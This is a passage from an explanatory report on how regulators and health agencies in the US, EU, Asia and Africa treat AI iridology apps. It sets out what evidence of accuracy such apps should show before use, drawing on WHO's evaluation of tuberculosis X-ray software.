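The FDA does not intend to examine products that are only for general wellness and carry a low risk. "Low risk" mostly refers to physical harm, so products that pierce the skin, sit inside the body or use lasers or radiation do not qualify. Photographing an eye involves none of these. The FDA acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate, but does not count this as a safety risk when the maker makes no disease claims. By that standard, an app that gave random readings could be low risk.

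The purpose requirement is harder to meet. Makers may claim that a product helps with weight, fitness, stress or sleep, or even that it improves the flow of qi, the "energy" of traditional Chinese medicine. They may mention a disease only in connection with a healthy lifestyle, for example by saying that exercise may help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. A product loses its wellness status if its label, advertising, screens or functions otherwise refer to a specific disease, or if its maker offers it for screening. It may suggest seeing a health professional, but may not name a disease or call the result abnormal.

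The 2026 guidance also lets wellness products estimate blood pressure or blood glucose with a light sensor. The maker must not offer them for managing a disease and must validate any values that look like clinical ones.

The table applies these rules to invented descriptions of the same iris app. The answers are interpretations of the guidance, not official decisions.

| The maker's description | United States | European Union |
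|---|---|---|
| "Screens for type 2 diabetes" | Device | Device, class IIa or higher |
| "Finds weak organs before you fall ill" | Probably a device | Probably a device, class IIa or higher |
| "Encourages daily walks, which may help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes" | Wellness, if the iris reading does not refer to the disease | Unclear, because fitness apps are exempt but software for preventing disease is not |
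| "Reads your personality, for entertainment" | Not a device | Not a device |

Some real apps fall between these rows. Health Test names no disease, but its list of "affected" organs implies that something is wrong. IrisInsight's app gives recommendations under a disclaimer that calls it entertainment. In the United States, the disclaimer alone would not settle the app's regulatory status. If the FDA noticed the app, it would also consider what the app does and shows.

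An app does not have to pass any test to qualify as a wellness product. The FDA warns that falling under its wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

A developer could instead sell an iris program to doctors as an aid to their judgement. The FDA updated its guidance on such software on the same day. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the more of a "black box" the software is to doctors, the more likely the FDA is to treat it as a device. A neural network that answers "diabetic" without giving reasons would be a clear example of a black box.

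### India, Indonesia and Pakistan

Researchers in India and Indonesia have built many of the iris classifiers in this literature. In April 2020, India extended its drug law to all medical devices, including software that the maker intends for diagnosis. The device rules would therefore cover a phone program like the one Damodaran and colleagues tested in Chennai if a company sold it as a diabetes test. An app sold as entertainment would probably fall outside the rules, as in the US and the EU.

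The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes lists of regulators whose decisions other countries can rely on. Its first list for medical devices, dated 1 July (WHO, 2026), has 12 entries, including the FDA, the EU network and the regulators of Brazil and China. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and every African country are missing. WHO compiled the provisional list from regulators it already recognised and from the management committee of an international forum of device regulators, so absence from it does not mean that a regulator failed an assessment.

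WHO added Indonesia's Food and Drug Authority to its main list of trusted regulators in December 2025 (WHO, 2025). However, Indonesia's Ministry of Health licenses medical devices, so a buyer can learn little from the listing about how an iris program would be checked. Pakistan's Medical Devices Rules date from 2017. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that neither Pakistan's nor India's drug regulator was on WHO's list at the time.

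### Africa

WHO rates national regulators on a scale from maturity level 1, where only some elements of a system exist, to level 4. Level 3 means the system is stable and works well. WHO's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025) found that seven of the 47 countries in its African Region had reached level 3, up from two in 2018. One was at level 2, 37 were at level 1, and there were no data for the other two.

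The number has since risen. Mozambique became the tenth African country at level 3 in August 2026, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026). That count includes Egypt, which belongs to a different WHO region.

These ratings are weak evidence of how well a country regulates software. Mozambique earned its rating for medicines and imported vaccines. WHO has only recently begun to rate device regulation in the same way, and in March 2026 Singapore became the first country to reach level 4 for devices (WHO, 2026).

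WHO's *Critical call* (2024) has more direct evidence on devices. It combines two surveys, from 2020 and 2023, which 40 African regulators answered:

| What the regulators reported | Number of 40 |
|---|---|
| A national law on medical devices | 18 |
| Definitions and risk classes based on international guidelines | 20 |
| All the recommended requirements before a device goes on sale | 3 |
| All the recommended controls on sellers and imports | 27 |
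| A full system for monitoring devices after sale | 11 |
| No system for monitoring devices after sale | 12 |
| The basic level of control overall | 5 |

The five countries with basic controls were Ghana, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Tanzania. Only Senegal and Tanzania reported every recommended element before, during and after sale. The regulators assessed themselves. Some of their answers are more than six years old, so controls may have improved since.

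This pattern of controls suits sellers of iris software. The most common controls cover imports and sellers, and they work best for physical shipments rather than phone apps that users download. Regulators would need checks before sale to ask for evidence of accuracy, and only three reported a complete set of such checks. The international definition of a medical device includes software, but half of the regulators had not adopted definitions based on it.

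The share of African regulators with legal power over devices rose from 51% in 2021 to 85% in 2025, according to the WHO progress report. But the report describes 40 of the 47 regulators as not fully functional, and the problems it lists include too little funding and limited capacity to regulate innovative products. Only 25 countries regularly check all kinds of medical products on the market.

Regulators with few staff also have more urgent work. When laboratories tested 437 samples of antibiotics and malaria medicines for WHO in 2019 and 2020, 190 had quality problems. A regulator will probably deal with bad malaria drugs before an iris app that costs a few dollars.

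### AI in traditional medicine

Governments and international bodies are also encouraging AI in traditional medicine. In 2025, WHO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) published a brief, *Mapping the application of artificial intelligence in traditional medicine*. The Guardian Nigeria's *WHO, ITU, WIPO partner on AI use in traditional medicine* describes it as a roadmap for using AI responsibly while protecting cultural heritage and control over data. The examples include programs that identify medicinal plants in Ghana and South Africa, and diagnostic tools in "Ayurgenomics", which combines the Indian tradition of Ayurveda with genetics.

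The brief maps how people use AI, and a tool's inclusion in it is not evidence that the tool works. In its short description of the brief, WIPO mentions regional examples and a 2024 treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge, but no standard for diagnostic accuracy.

A botanist can check whether a program has named a plant correctly, and a laboratory can test a compound from that plant. A program that diagnoses disease needs to be compared with a reference standard, whatever tradition it comes from. A developer could present a program that diagnoses disease from the iris of the eye as part of the same movement, and benefit from the reputation of the plant research without making that comparison.

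Cultural heritage is a weak argument for iridology in any case. Its charts are European and American in origin, not Indian, Indonesian or African.

### The Australian rebate decision

Governments can act against iridology without banning it, as Australia has done. The Australian government subsidises private health insurance through a rebate on premiums. On 1 April 2019, after a government review had found no clear evidence that they worked, it removed iridology and 15 other natural therapies from the treatments this insurance could cover.

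The government stopped subsidising iridology, but iridologists could continue to practise and clients could continue to pay them. The government then commissioned new reviews to find out whether any of the therapies should be subsidised again. The review by Maujean and colleagues concluded, with low certainty, that iridology does not work, which gave the government no reason to restore the rebate.

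A regulator that wants to ban a product usually has to show that it is harmful or that its maker broke a rule. An insurer or government deciding what to pay for can ask for evidence that the treatment works. Low-certainty evidence is therefore enough to justify refusing a subsidy, even though it would be a poor basis for a ban.

The decision would do little to stop an AI iridology app, because someone who buys readings on a phone does not need an insurer.

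### Others who can refuse a product

Insurers are one of several groups that can turn down a product when the regulator does not:

| Who | What they can refuse | What they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Paying for iris readings | Apps and sessions that people pay for themselves |
| Hospitals | Using the program on their patients | Patients using it at home |
| Health ministries | Buying kiosks or handheld devices for public clinics | Private sales |
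| Donors | Funding a screening project | Products too cheap to need a donor |
| App stores | Listing the app | Websites, and devices that come with their own software |
| Professional bodies | Letting their members diagnose this way | People outside the profession |

Ministries and donors may have the most influence over the devices that iris researchers propose. Poor rural patients are unlikely to buy the handheld device that Samant proposes for them, so a public programme or a charity would probably have to. WHO says its list of device authorities is for procurement agencies as well as regulators, and leaves the decision and the responsibility to them. A ministry can therefore set conditions for a purchase even if its national regulator has none.

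App stores have the widest reach. In 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group published guidance on apps that people download from online platforms. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explains that a store can sometimes count as a distributor or importer of a medical device under EU law, and Osborne Clarke's *New MDCG guidelines put online stores and software developers on the medtech* (2025) adds that this brings specific obligations. An app store that had to check for a CE mark would have a reason to ask about an app like Health Test, which appears in the Medical category. However, whether an app needs a CE mark depends on how its maker describes it, and an entertainment app doesn't need one. The guidance also applies only in the EU, so a store could remove an app there and keep selling it in Nairobi or Jakarta.

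### Do strict rules protect patients or shut out cheap tools?

People who favour lighter rules can point to a real need, since many people with diabetes in India are undiagnosed and a phone costs far less than a laboratory. Approval takes time and money, which is easier for large foreign companies than for a university team in Surabaya or Chennai. In the African survey, 28 of the 40 regulators charged fees. If the rules keep out a tool that works, people go undiagnosed as a result.

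If Samant and Agarwal's reported accuracy held up in a clinic, their program would find 28 of the 30 undiagnosed people among the 930 adults in the earlier screening example by sending 113 for a blood test. Finding 28 by testing people at random would take nearly 870 blood tests. A tool that accurate would greatly benefit a poor district.

Now suppose that the program labels half of all people ill at random. It sends 465 people for blood tests, and 15 of them have diabetes. The district would have found just as many by testing 465 people chosen at random, without buying the program. The program labels the other 15 people with diabetes healthy, and some of them may ignore symptoms that would otherwise have taken them to a doctor.

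Supporters of strong regulation also argue that it need not reduce access. *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa*, published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, describes robust regulatory systems as essential for timely and equitable access to medical products. There is some evidence that regulators can be both fast and careful. According to WHO, African regulators working through a joint forum cut the time for assessing a clinical trial from between six months and a year to 30 days for expedited applications. Those were trials of medicines and vaccines, and software may be harder to assess for regulators who have little experience of it.

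The strongest objection to strict rules is that a weak regulator cannot enforce them evenly. An honest developer applies for approval, pays the fee and waits, while a less honest one calls the same kind of program a wellness app and starts selling. Strict rules can then delay the better product and leave the worse one on sale. This is a good reason to check products already on the market and make sure their labels match what they do, but not to stop requiring evidence, because then neither developer would have to show that its program works.

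Google's retinal screening program, which more than 600,000 patients in India have used, suggests that a developer can meet a high standard of evidence and still reach people in poorer countries. But Google has far more money than most developers, so its success doesn't show that a small local team could do the same. A small team can afford a masked comparison with a blood test, and iris researchers already have phones, clinics and often blood results.

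In August 2026, health ministers from WHO's African Region adopted a new strategy for regulating medical products until 2035. It will cover diagnostics and devices as well as medicines, according to Channel Africa's *African Health Ministers adopt 10-year strategy to boost medical product regulation*. Even if the strategy succeeds, many of the region's regulators will spend the next few years building basic controls, and buyers will have to judge diagnostic software for themselves.

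## What evidence to require before deployment

A health ministry or small regulator can't repeat a developer's experiments, but it can decide what evidence it must see before anyone uses a program on patients. The requirements below are ordered from least to most expensive, so an agency with few staff can stop at the first one a program fails. The agency can check the intended use and the reference standard by reading the developer's documents. Only a program that also passes tests on existing photographs needs a study in a clinic.

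The closest published precedent for these requirements is a draft specification from WHO (2024) for software that looks for tuberculosis (TB) in chest X-rays in place of a radiologist. It sets out what manufacturers must show to obtain prequalification, WHO's check of a product's quality, safety and performance. In the table, "synthesis" marks requirements that are not in the draft but follow from the faults described in earlier sections. The order of the requirements is also a synthesis.

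| Requirement | What failure looks like | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A stated use | "Assesses the health of your organs" | WHO draft |
| 2. A target fixed by an independent reference standard | An iridologist supplied the correct answers | WHO draft |
| 3. A frozen program, tested on people from another site | The only result is from cross-validation, or the program has changed since the test | WHO draft, except that freezing the cut-off is synthesis |
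| 4. Control tests for shortcuts | The program does as well with the iris covered | Synthesis |
| 5. A prospective, masked study of consecutive patients | Researchers compared known patients with healthy volunteers | WHO draft prefers a prospective study; insisting on one is synthesis |
| 6. Comparison with the cheapest existing test | A few questions about age and weight do as well | Synthesis; the WHO draft compares software with radiologists |
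| 7. Monitoring | Nobody knows how many positive results a blood test confirmed | WHO draft |

### Reading the documents

A program's accuracy varies between groups of people. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* separates TB screening from triage, which means sorting people who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors. Typically, fewer than 5% of people screened have TB, compared with 10% to 20% in triage, and the disease is more likely to be at an early stage in people found through screening. A developer should therefore state who will be tested, where, by whom, and what happens after a positive result. For example, "Adults without a diabetes diagnosis, photographed by a nurse at a village clinic, with a blood test for everyone who is positive" is specific enough to check against the evidence.

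WHO's draft covers software that replaces a human reader but not software that only assists one. Buyers whose clinics have no radiologist should ignore that distinction, because the assisting software would in practice make the decision.

For the reference standard, WHO states that studies of agreement alone are not sufficient. That rules out an iris program whose only evidence is that it agrees with iridologists. The reference standard for TB is a laboratory test that finds the bacteria, and for diabetes it would be a blood test. The draft lets manufacturers justify alternatives, including another program's output, but using that output could pass one program's errors on to the next.

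A milder form of this problem occurs in good studies. Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the analog divide*, tested a program called Genki on X-rays of 1,466 people in Ho Chi Minh City. Only people whose X-ray looked abnormal to a radiologist or to a second program, qXR, had a sputum test. The researchers counted everyone else as free of TB. If the radiologist and qXR both missed someone's TB, a negative result from Genki counted as correct. This design avoided hundreds of sputum tests, but Genki's 91% sensitivity applies only to cases that the radiologist or qXR had flagged. An agency should ask how many people never had the reference test.

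### Testing the program on existing pictures

Freezing a program means fixing every number inside it, including the cut-off, and recording the version before the test begins. Otherwise the developer can adjust it until the result looks good.

Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, show how much the cut-off matters. They ran CAD4TB, a program that WHO recommends, on X-rays from 501 South Africans with TB and 938 without. The program scores each X-ray from 0 to 100, and its developer had set the cut-off at 50. To catch 90% of the cases, the researchers had to lower it to 5. Even a cut-off of 10 caught only 85%, so the developer's cut-off would have missed at least 15%. The researchers chose 5 after seeing the results, so it would still need to be tested on new people.

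Test results also apply only to the version tested. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) note that companies regularly release new versions that they claim are improved, and that nobody had independently compared the versions of this program before.

WHO's draft requires test data that are independent of the training data and come from at least two of WHO's six regions. A useful first test of an iris program can be much smaller. An agency could ask a hospital to photograph 100 people with diabetes and 100 without, withhold the diagnoses from the program's developers, and have the program run once on the photographs without further changes. A program that was guessing at random would have about a 0.3% chance of getting 120 or more of the 200 right, and one that was 90% accurate would almost never get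 fewer than 160 right.

Known patients and healthy volunteers are acceptable at this stage because they usually make the task easier. If a program fails on them, there is no need to test it on harder cases.

A program that passes could still be using a shortcut that exists at both sites, so the agency should ask for the control tests described earlier, starting with the comparison against age and sex alone. The closest request in WHO's draft is for separate results by age group, other illnesses and how the images were taken.

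### A study of ordinary patients

In the next study, a clinic invites every eligible adult in the order they arrive, photographs them, and gives all of them the blood test. No information passes between the laboratory and the program. Staff with ordinary training take the photographs. The study then includes the mild disease, other illnesses and blurred photographs that the clinic will encounter after it buys the program.

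WHO's draft prefers prospective studies but allows well-designed comparisons of known cases and controls as a supplement. That is reasonable for TB because it causes lung damage that is visible on an X-ray and that radiologists already look for. There is more reason to require a prospective study when nobody has shown that the picture contains a sign of the disease.

The size of the study depends mainly on how many people in it have the disease. To measure a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

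n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

people with the disease. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 = 138.3, or 139 people. Scott and colleagues used the same target and give 138. If 10% of the people at the clinic have the disease, the study needs about 1,390 participants.

| Share of participants with the disease | Participants needed for 139 cases |
|---|---|
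| 50%, when researchers recruit patients and controls separately | 278 |
| 10% | 1,390 |
| 3.2%, as in the earlier example of undiagnosed diabetes | About 4,340 |
| 2% | 6,950 |

The first row helps explain why developers like to recruit known patients. The number of cases also varies by chance, so a study of exactly 1,390 people would have too few about half the time. Researchers should keep recruiting until they have 139 cases. Ten clinics could each recruit about 139 participants.

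The Vietnamese study had 1,466 participants, but only 58 of them had TB. Genki detected 53 of those cases (91.4%, with a confidence interval of 81% to 97%). These results are consistent with the program missing anywhere from one case in thirty to one in five.

WHO's draft recommends larger studies, with more than 3,100 people for triage and more than 15,350 for screening, because they must also show that the software is not much worse than human readers. These figures assume that the readers catch 90% of cases and that the software is really only one percentage point worse. If it is five points worse, the draft's tables call for 8,280 and 41,900 people, so a manufacturer could meet the recommended minimum for a prospective study and still have too few participants. The minimum for case-control studies, 760 people with TB and 1,500 without, already assumes the five-point gap.

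The same study can include the cheapest existing test. For diabetes, that could be a short questionnaire on age, weight and family history, or a finger-prick glucose test. The program has to find more cases than the questionnaire for the same number of follow-up blood tests, or cost less than the finger-prick test per case found. Google's program for reading photographs of the outer eye failed a comparison of this kind for reduced kidney function among the Atlanta veterans.

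### Monitoring

*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) warns that a program's performance can drift when the software, cameras or patients change, and calls for a new check after every substantial update.

A clinic can monitor a program cheaply by recording how many positive results the follow-up test confirms. It also has to test some of the people with negative results to find missed cases. Suppose 10% of the people tested have diabetes, and the clinic gives a blood test to 100 people with negative results from an iris program. About one of the 100 will have diabetes if the program has the sensitivity and specificity that Samant and Agarwal reported for 200 people, compared with about ten if its results are no better than chance. The agency should decide in advance what number would make it suspend the program.

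### Why an implausible method needs stronger evidence

Most positive results for implausible methods are wrong, even when the studies are careful. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 untested methods work, and that studies detect 80% of those (a power of 80%) and wrongly give a positive result for 5% of the rest. The studies will report success for 8 methods that work and about 50 that do not, so one positive study raises the chance that a method works from 1% to about 14%.

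Now suppose the studies are poorly designed, with patients and controls photographed in different rooms or features chosen before the data is split, and half of the useless methods get positive results. There are still 8 true successes, but now 495 false ones, so a method with a positive study has only a 1.6% chance of working.

The likelihood ratio of a positive study is its power divided by its false positive rate. This ratio is 80% / 5% = 16 for the sound design and 80% / 50% = 1.6 for the poor one.

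| Chance that the method works before any study | After one poorly designed positive study | After one sound positive study | After two independent sound positive studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 14% | 72% |
| 10% | 15% | 64% | 97% |
| 50% | 62% | 94% | 99.6% |

Nobody has measured the 1% starting estimate, and a supporter of iridology could call it prejudice. There are reasons for a low estimate. The people who made the iris charts used no controls, and masked trials found no evidence that the method detects kidney disease, gallbladder disease or colorectal cancer. But the exact starting point matters less as good evidence accumulates. Someone who starts at 1% and someone who starts at 10% should both think the method probably works after two sound studies support it.

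A sensible rule is to require one sound study of a program that looks for a known sign of disease, and at least two, by different teams at different sites, when the sign is unknown. Repeating a poor design does not help, because a difference in lighting that produced the first positive result will also produce the next. A dozen iris papers with the same flaw can therefore provide little more evidence than one.

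### Applying the requirements to two kinds of program

The table applies the sequence to Samant and Agarwal's iris program for diabetes and to programs that screen the retina for diabetic damage.

| Requirement | Iris-chart program | Retinopathy screening |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Screening in rural areas, but the researchers tested known patients | People with diabetes who have no retinopathy diagnosis |
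| Reference standard | Passed, with a blood glucose test | Passed, with masked expert readers and extra scans |
| Frozen program at another site | Failed, because nobody has done it | Passed by several products |
| Control tests | Not done | Less important, because doctors can see the damage in the picture |
| Prospective, masked study | Not done | Passed by AEYE Health's system, among others |
| Cheapest existing test | Not done | Depends on what human graders cost locally |
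| Monitoring | Not in use | Google checked a random sample of its patients in India |

The iris program's one real strength is its blood tests, but it fails the third requirement. Iuliano and colleagues add that the published iris programs lack defined diagnostic cut-offs and a consistent way of taking the pictures, so a buyer would not know which version to freeze. An agency could ask the developer for the 200-photograph test. If the program passed that and the control tests, it would need a study of about 4,340 adults without a diabetes diagnosis, and then a second study elsewhere.

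The retinopathy column combines results from several products, and a new company can't claim them as its own. An agency should ask each company the same questions about the version it is offering.

### Is an imperfect test better than none?

Developers can argue that these requirements are too strict for places with no laboratory within reach, because a test that is sometimes wrong still helps more than no test.

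Suppose the test is no better than a coin toss. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have diabetes, it will miss about 50 cases and wrongly flag about 450 people who don't have the disease. Its result doesn't change anyone's chance of having diabetes, so giving blood tests to the people it flags finds no more cases than giving the same number of blood tests to people chosen at random.

People may still act on the result, and without a laboratory nobody can correct the 450 false alarms. Iuliano and colleagues warn that relying on iridology can delay a diagnosis, and that false alarms can cause anxiety and unnecessary investigations.

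The argument is much better for a weak test that carries some information, as CAD4TB did in South Africa. At 90% sensitivity, its specificity was only 44.9%, far below WHO's 70% minimum for a TB screening test. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90% / 55.1%, or about 1.6. Among 1,000 people, 26 of them with TB, 560 would test positive and go on to a sputum test, including 23 of the 26. A random group of 560 would include about 15.

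Scott and colleagues also compared the cost of each case found and treated. Giving everyone a molecular sputum test cost $4,698 per case. Testing only the people whom the software flagged cost between $2,207 and $3,745, but the diagnostic yield fell from 65% to between 40% and 59%. A programme with a fixed budget might reasonably accept that loss. Many of the controls had symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray, so the software might raise fewer false alarms among the general public.

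An agency can only make this trade if it knows the test's sensitivity and specificity in people like those it will test. Without those figures, it can't tell a weak test from one that performs no better than chance.

### How WHO evaluated software for tuberculosis

Many countries have too few radiologists to read the chest X-rays that TB screening produces, and several companies sell software that reads them. WHO organised a shared evaluation so that each country would not have to test every product itself.

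An earlier WHO assessment had concluded that a fair test needs a standard set of X-rays, with the diagnosis for each person, that developers can't use for training. In 2020, WHO's expert panel considered independent evaluations that met this condition. They covered three products, which were all the ones with a European CE mark by January of that year. The panel did not know the brand names. The evaluators set each program's cut-off so that it caught 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed TB, and compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same studies. The ranges come from the draft specification:

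| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Screening, human readers | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Triage, software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Triage, human readers | 89–96% | 36–63% |

The panel concluded that there was little difference between software and people, and in 2021 WHO recommended such software for people aged 15 and over. WHO adds that the comparison may understate the software's value, because the doctors who read X-rays in many clinics are less skilled than the readers in these studies.

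The software's sensitivity is close to 90% only because the evaluators chose cut-offs to make it so after seeing the scores. WHO acknowledges in the draft specification that the sensitivity with a cut-off fixed in advance is unclear. The specificity ranges are also worryingly wide. In screening, a program at the bottom of the range would falsely flag 77% of healthy people, and one at the top would flag 34%.

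New products and versions soon appeared, so in 2024 WHO invited all manufacturers to submit their software. According to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), the patient group EATG's copy of the WHO announcement, the foundation FIND tested the submissions on its own platform. WHO's advisory group judged the results in January 2025, and six products met the standard. WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15, and people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment.

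*FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2025) describes a test set of almost 20,000 X-rays from five WHO regions. FIND does not share the X-rays with developers, so they cannot tune their programs on them, and it tests every product on the same images. It can also retest a new version without recruiting more patients. The paper's description does not break the X-rays down by site or by patients' age and sex, which makes it hard for a country to judge how closely the patients resemble its own population.

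In 2026 WHO added TB software to its prequalification scheme as a pilot, according to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*. Only products that have already passed WHO's policy assessment can apply. Where a prequalification scheme exists, products that WHO recommends for TB must complete it within two years to remain eligible for WHO procurement, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to provide the evidence.

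### Relying on another agency's work

Among regulators, reliance means using another agency's assessment instead of repeating it. WHO did this for the first TB diagnostic test it prequalified, using a review by Singapore's regulator along with the manufacturer's information. An agency with two or three staff can do the same if it checks that the earlier review covered the same version and use, and similar patients and equipment.

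In the South African study, CAD4TB performed worse in some groups of patients than in others, even though WHO had recommended it. Its AUC was 0.76 in people with HIV and 0.85 in people without it. It was also lower in people without symptoms (0.79), whom community screening is mainly meant to find, than in people with symptoms (0.85).

Countries can therefore add a small check of their own. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand (2025) tested CAD4TB on 1,012 X-rays from a dataset made to represent the Thai population. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a short prospective study among the people the programme will screen, to confirm that the chosen cut-off catches enough cases and to count the follow-up tests that cut-off will require.

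A similar library for eye photographs would let agencies test iris programs without running their own studies. A university or a WHO partner could collect photographs with blood test results from several countries and withhold them from developers. A small team in Chennai or Surabaya could then submit its program once instead of paying for a separate test in every country.

Agencies should also check what an approval elsewhere was based on. If the maker certified the product itself, or sells it as a wellness product, there may be no assessment for another regulator to rely on.
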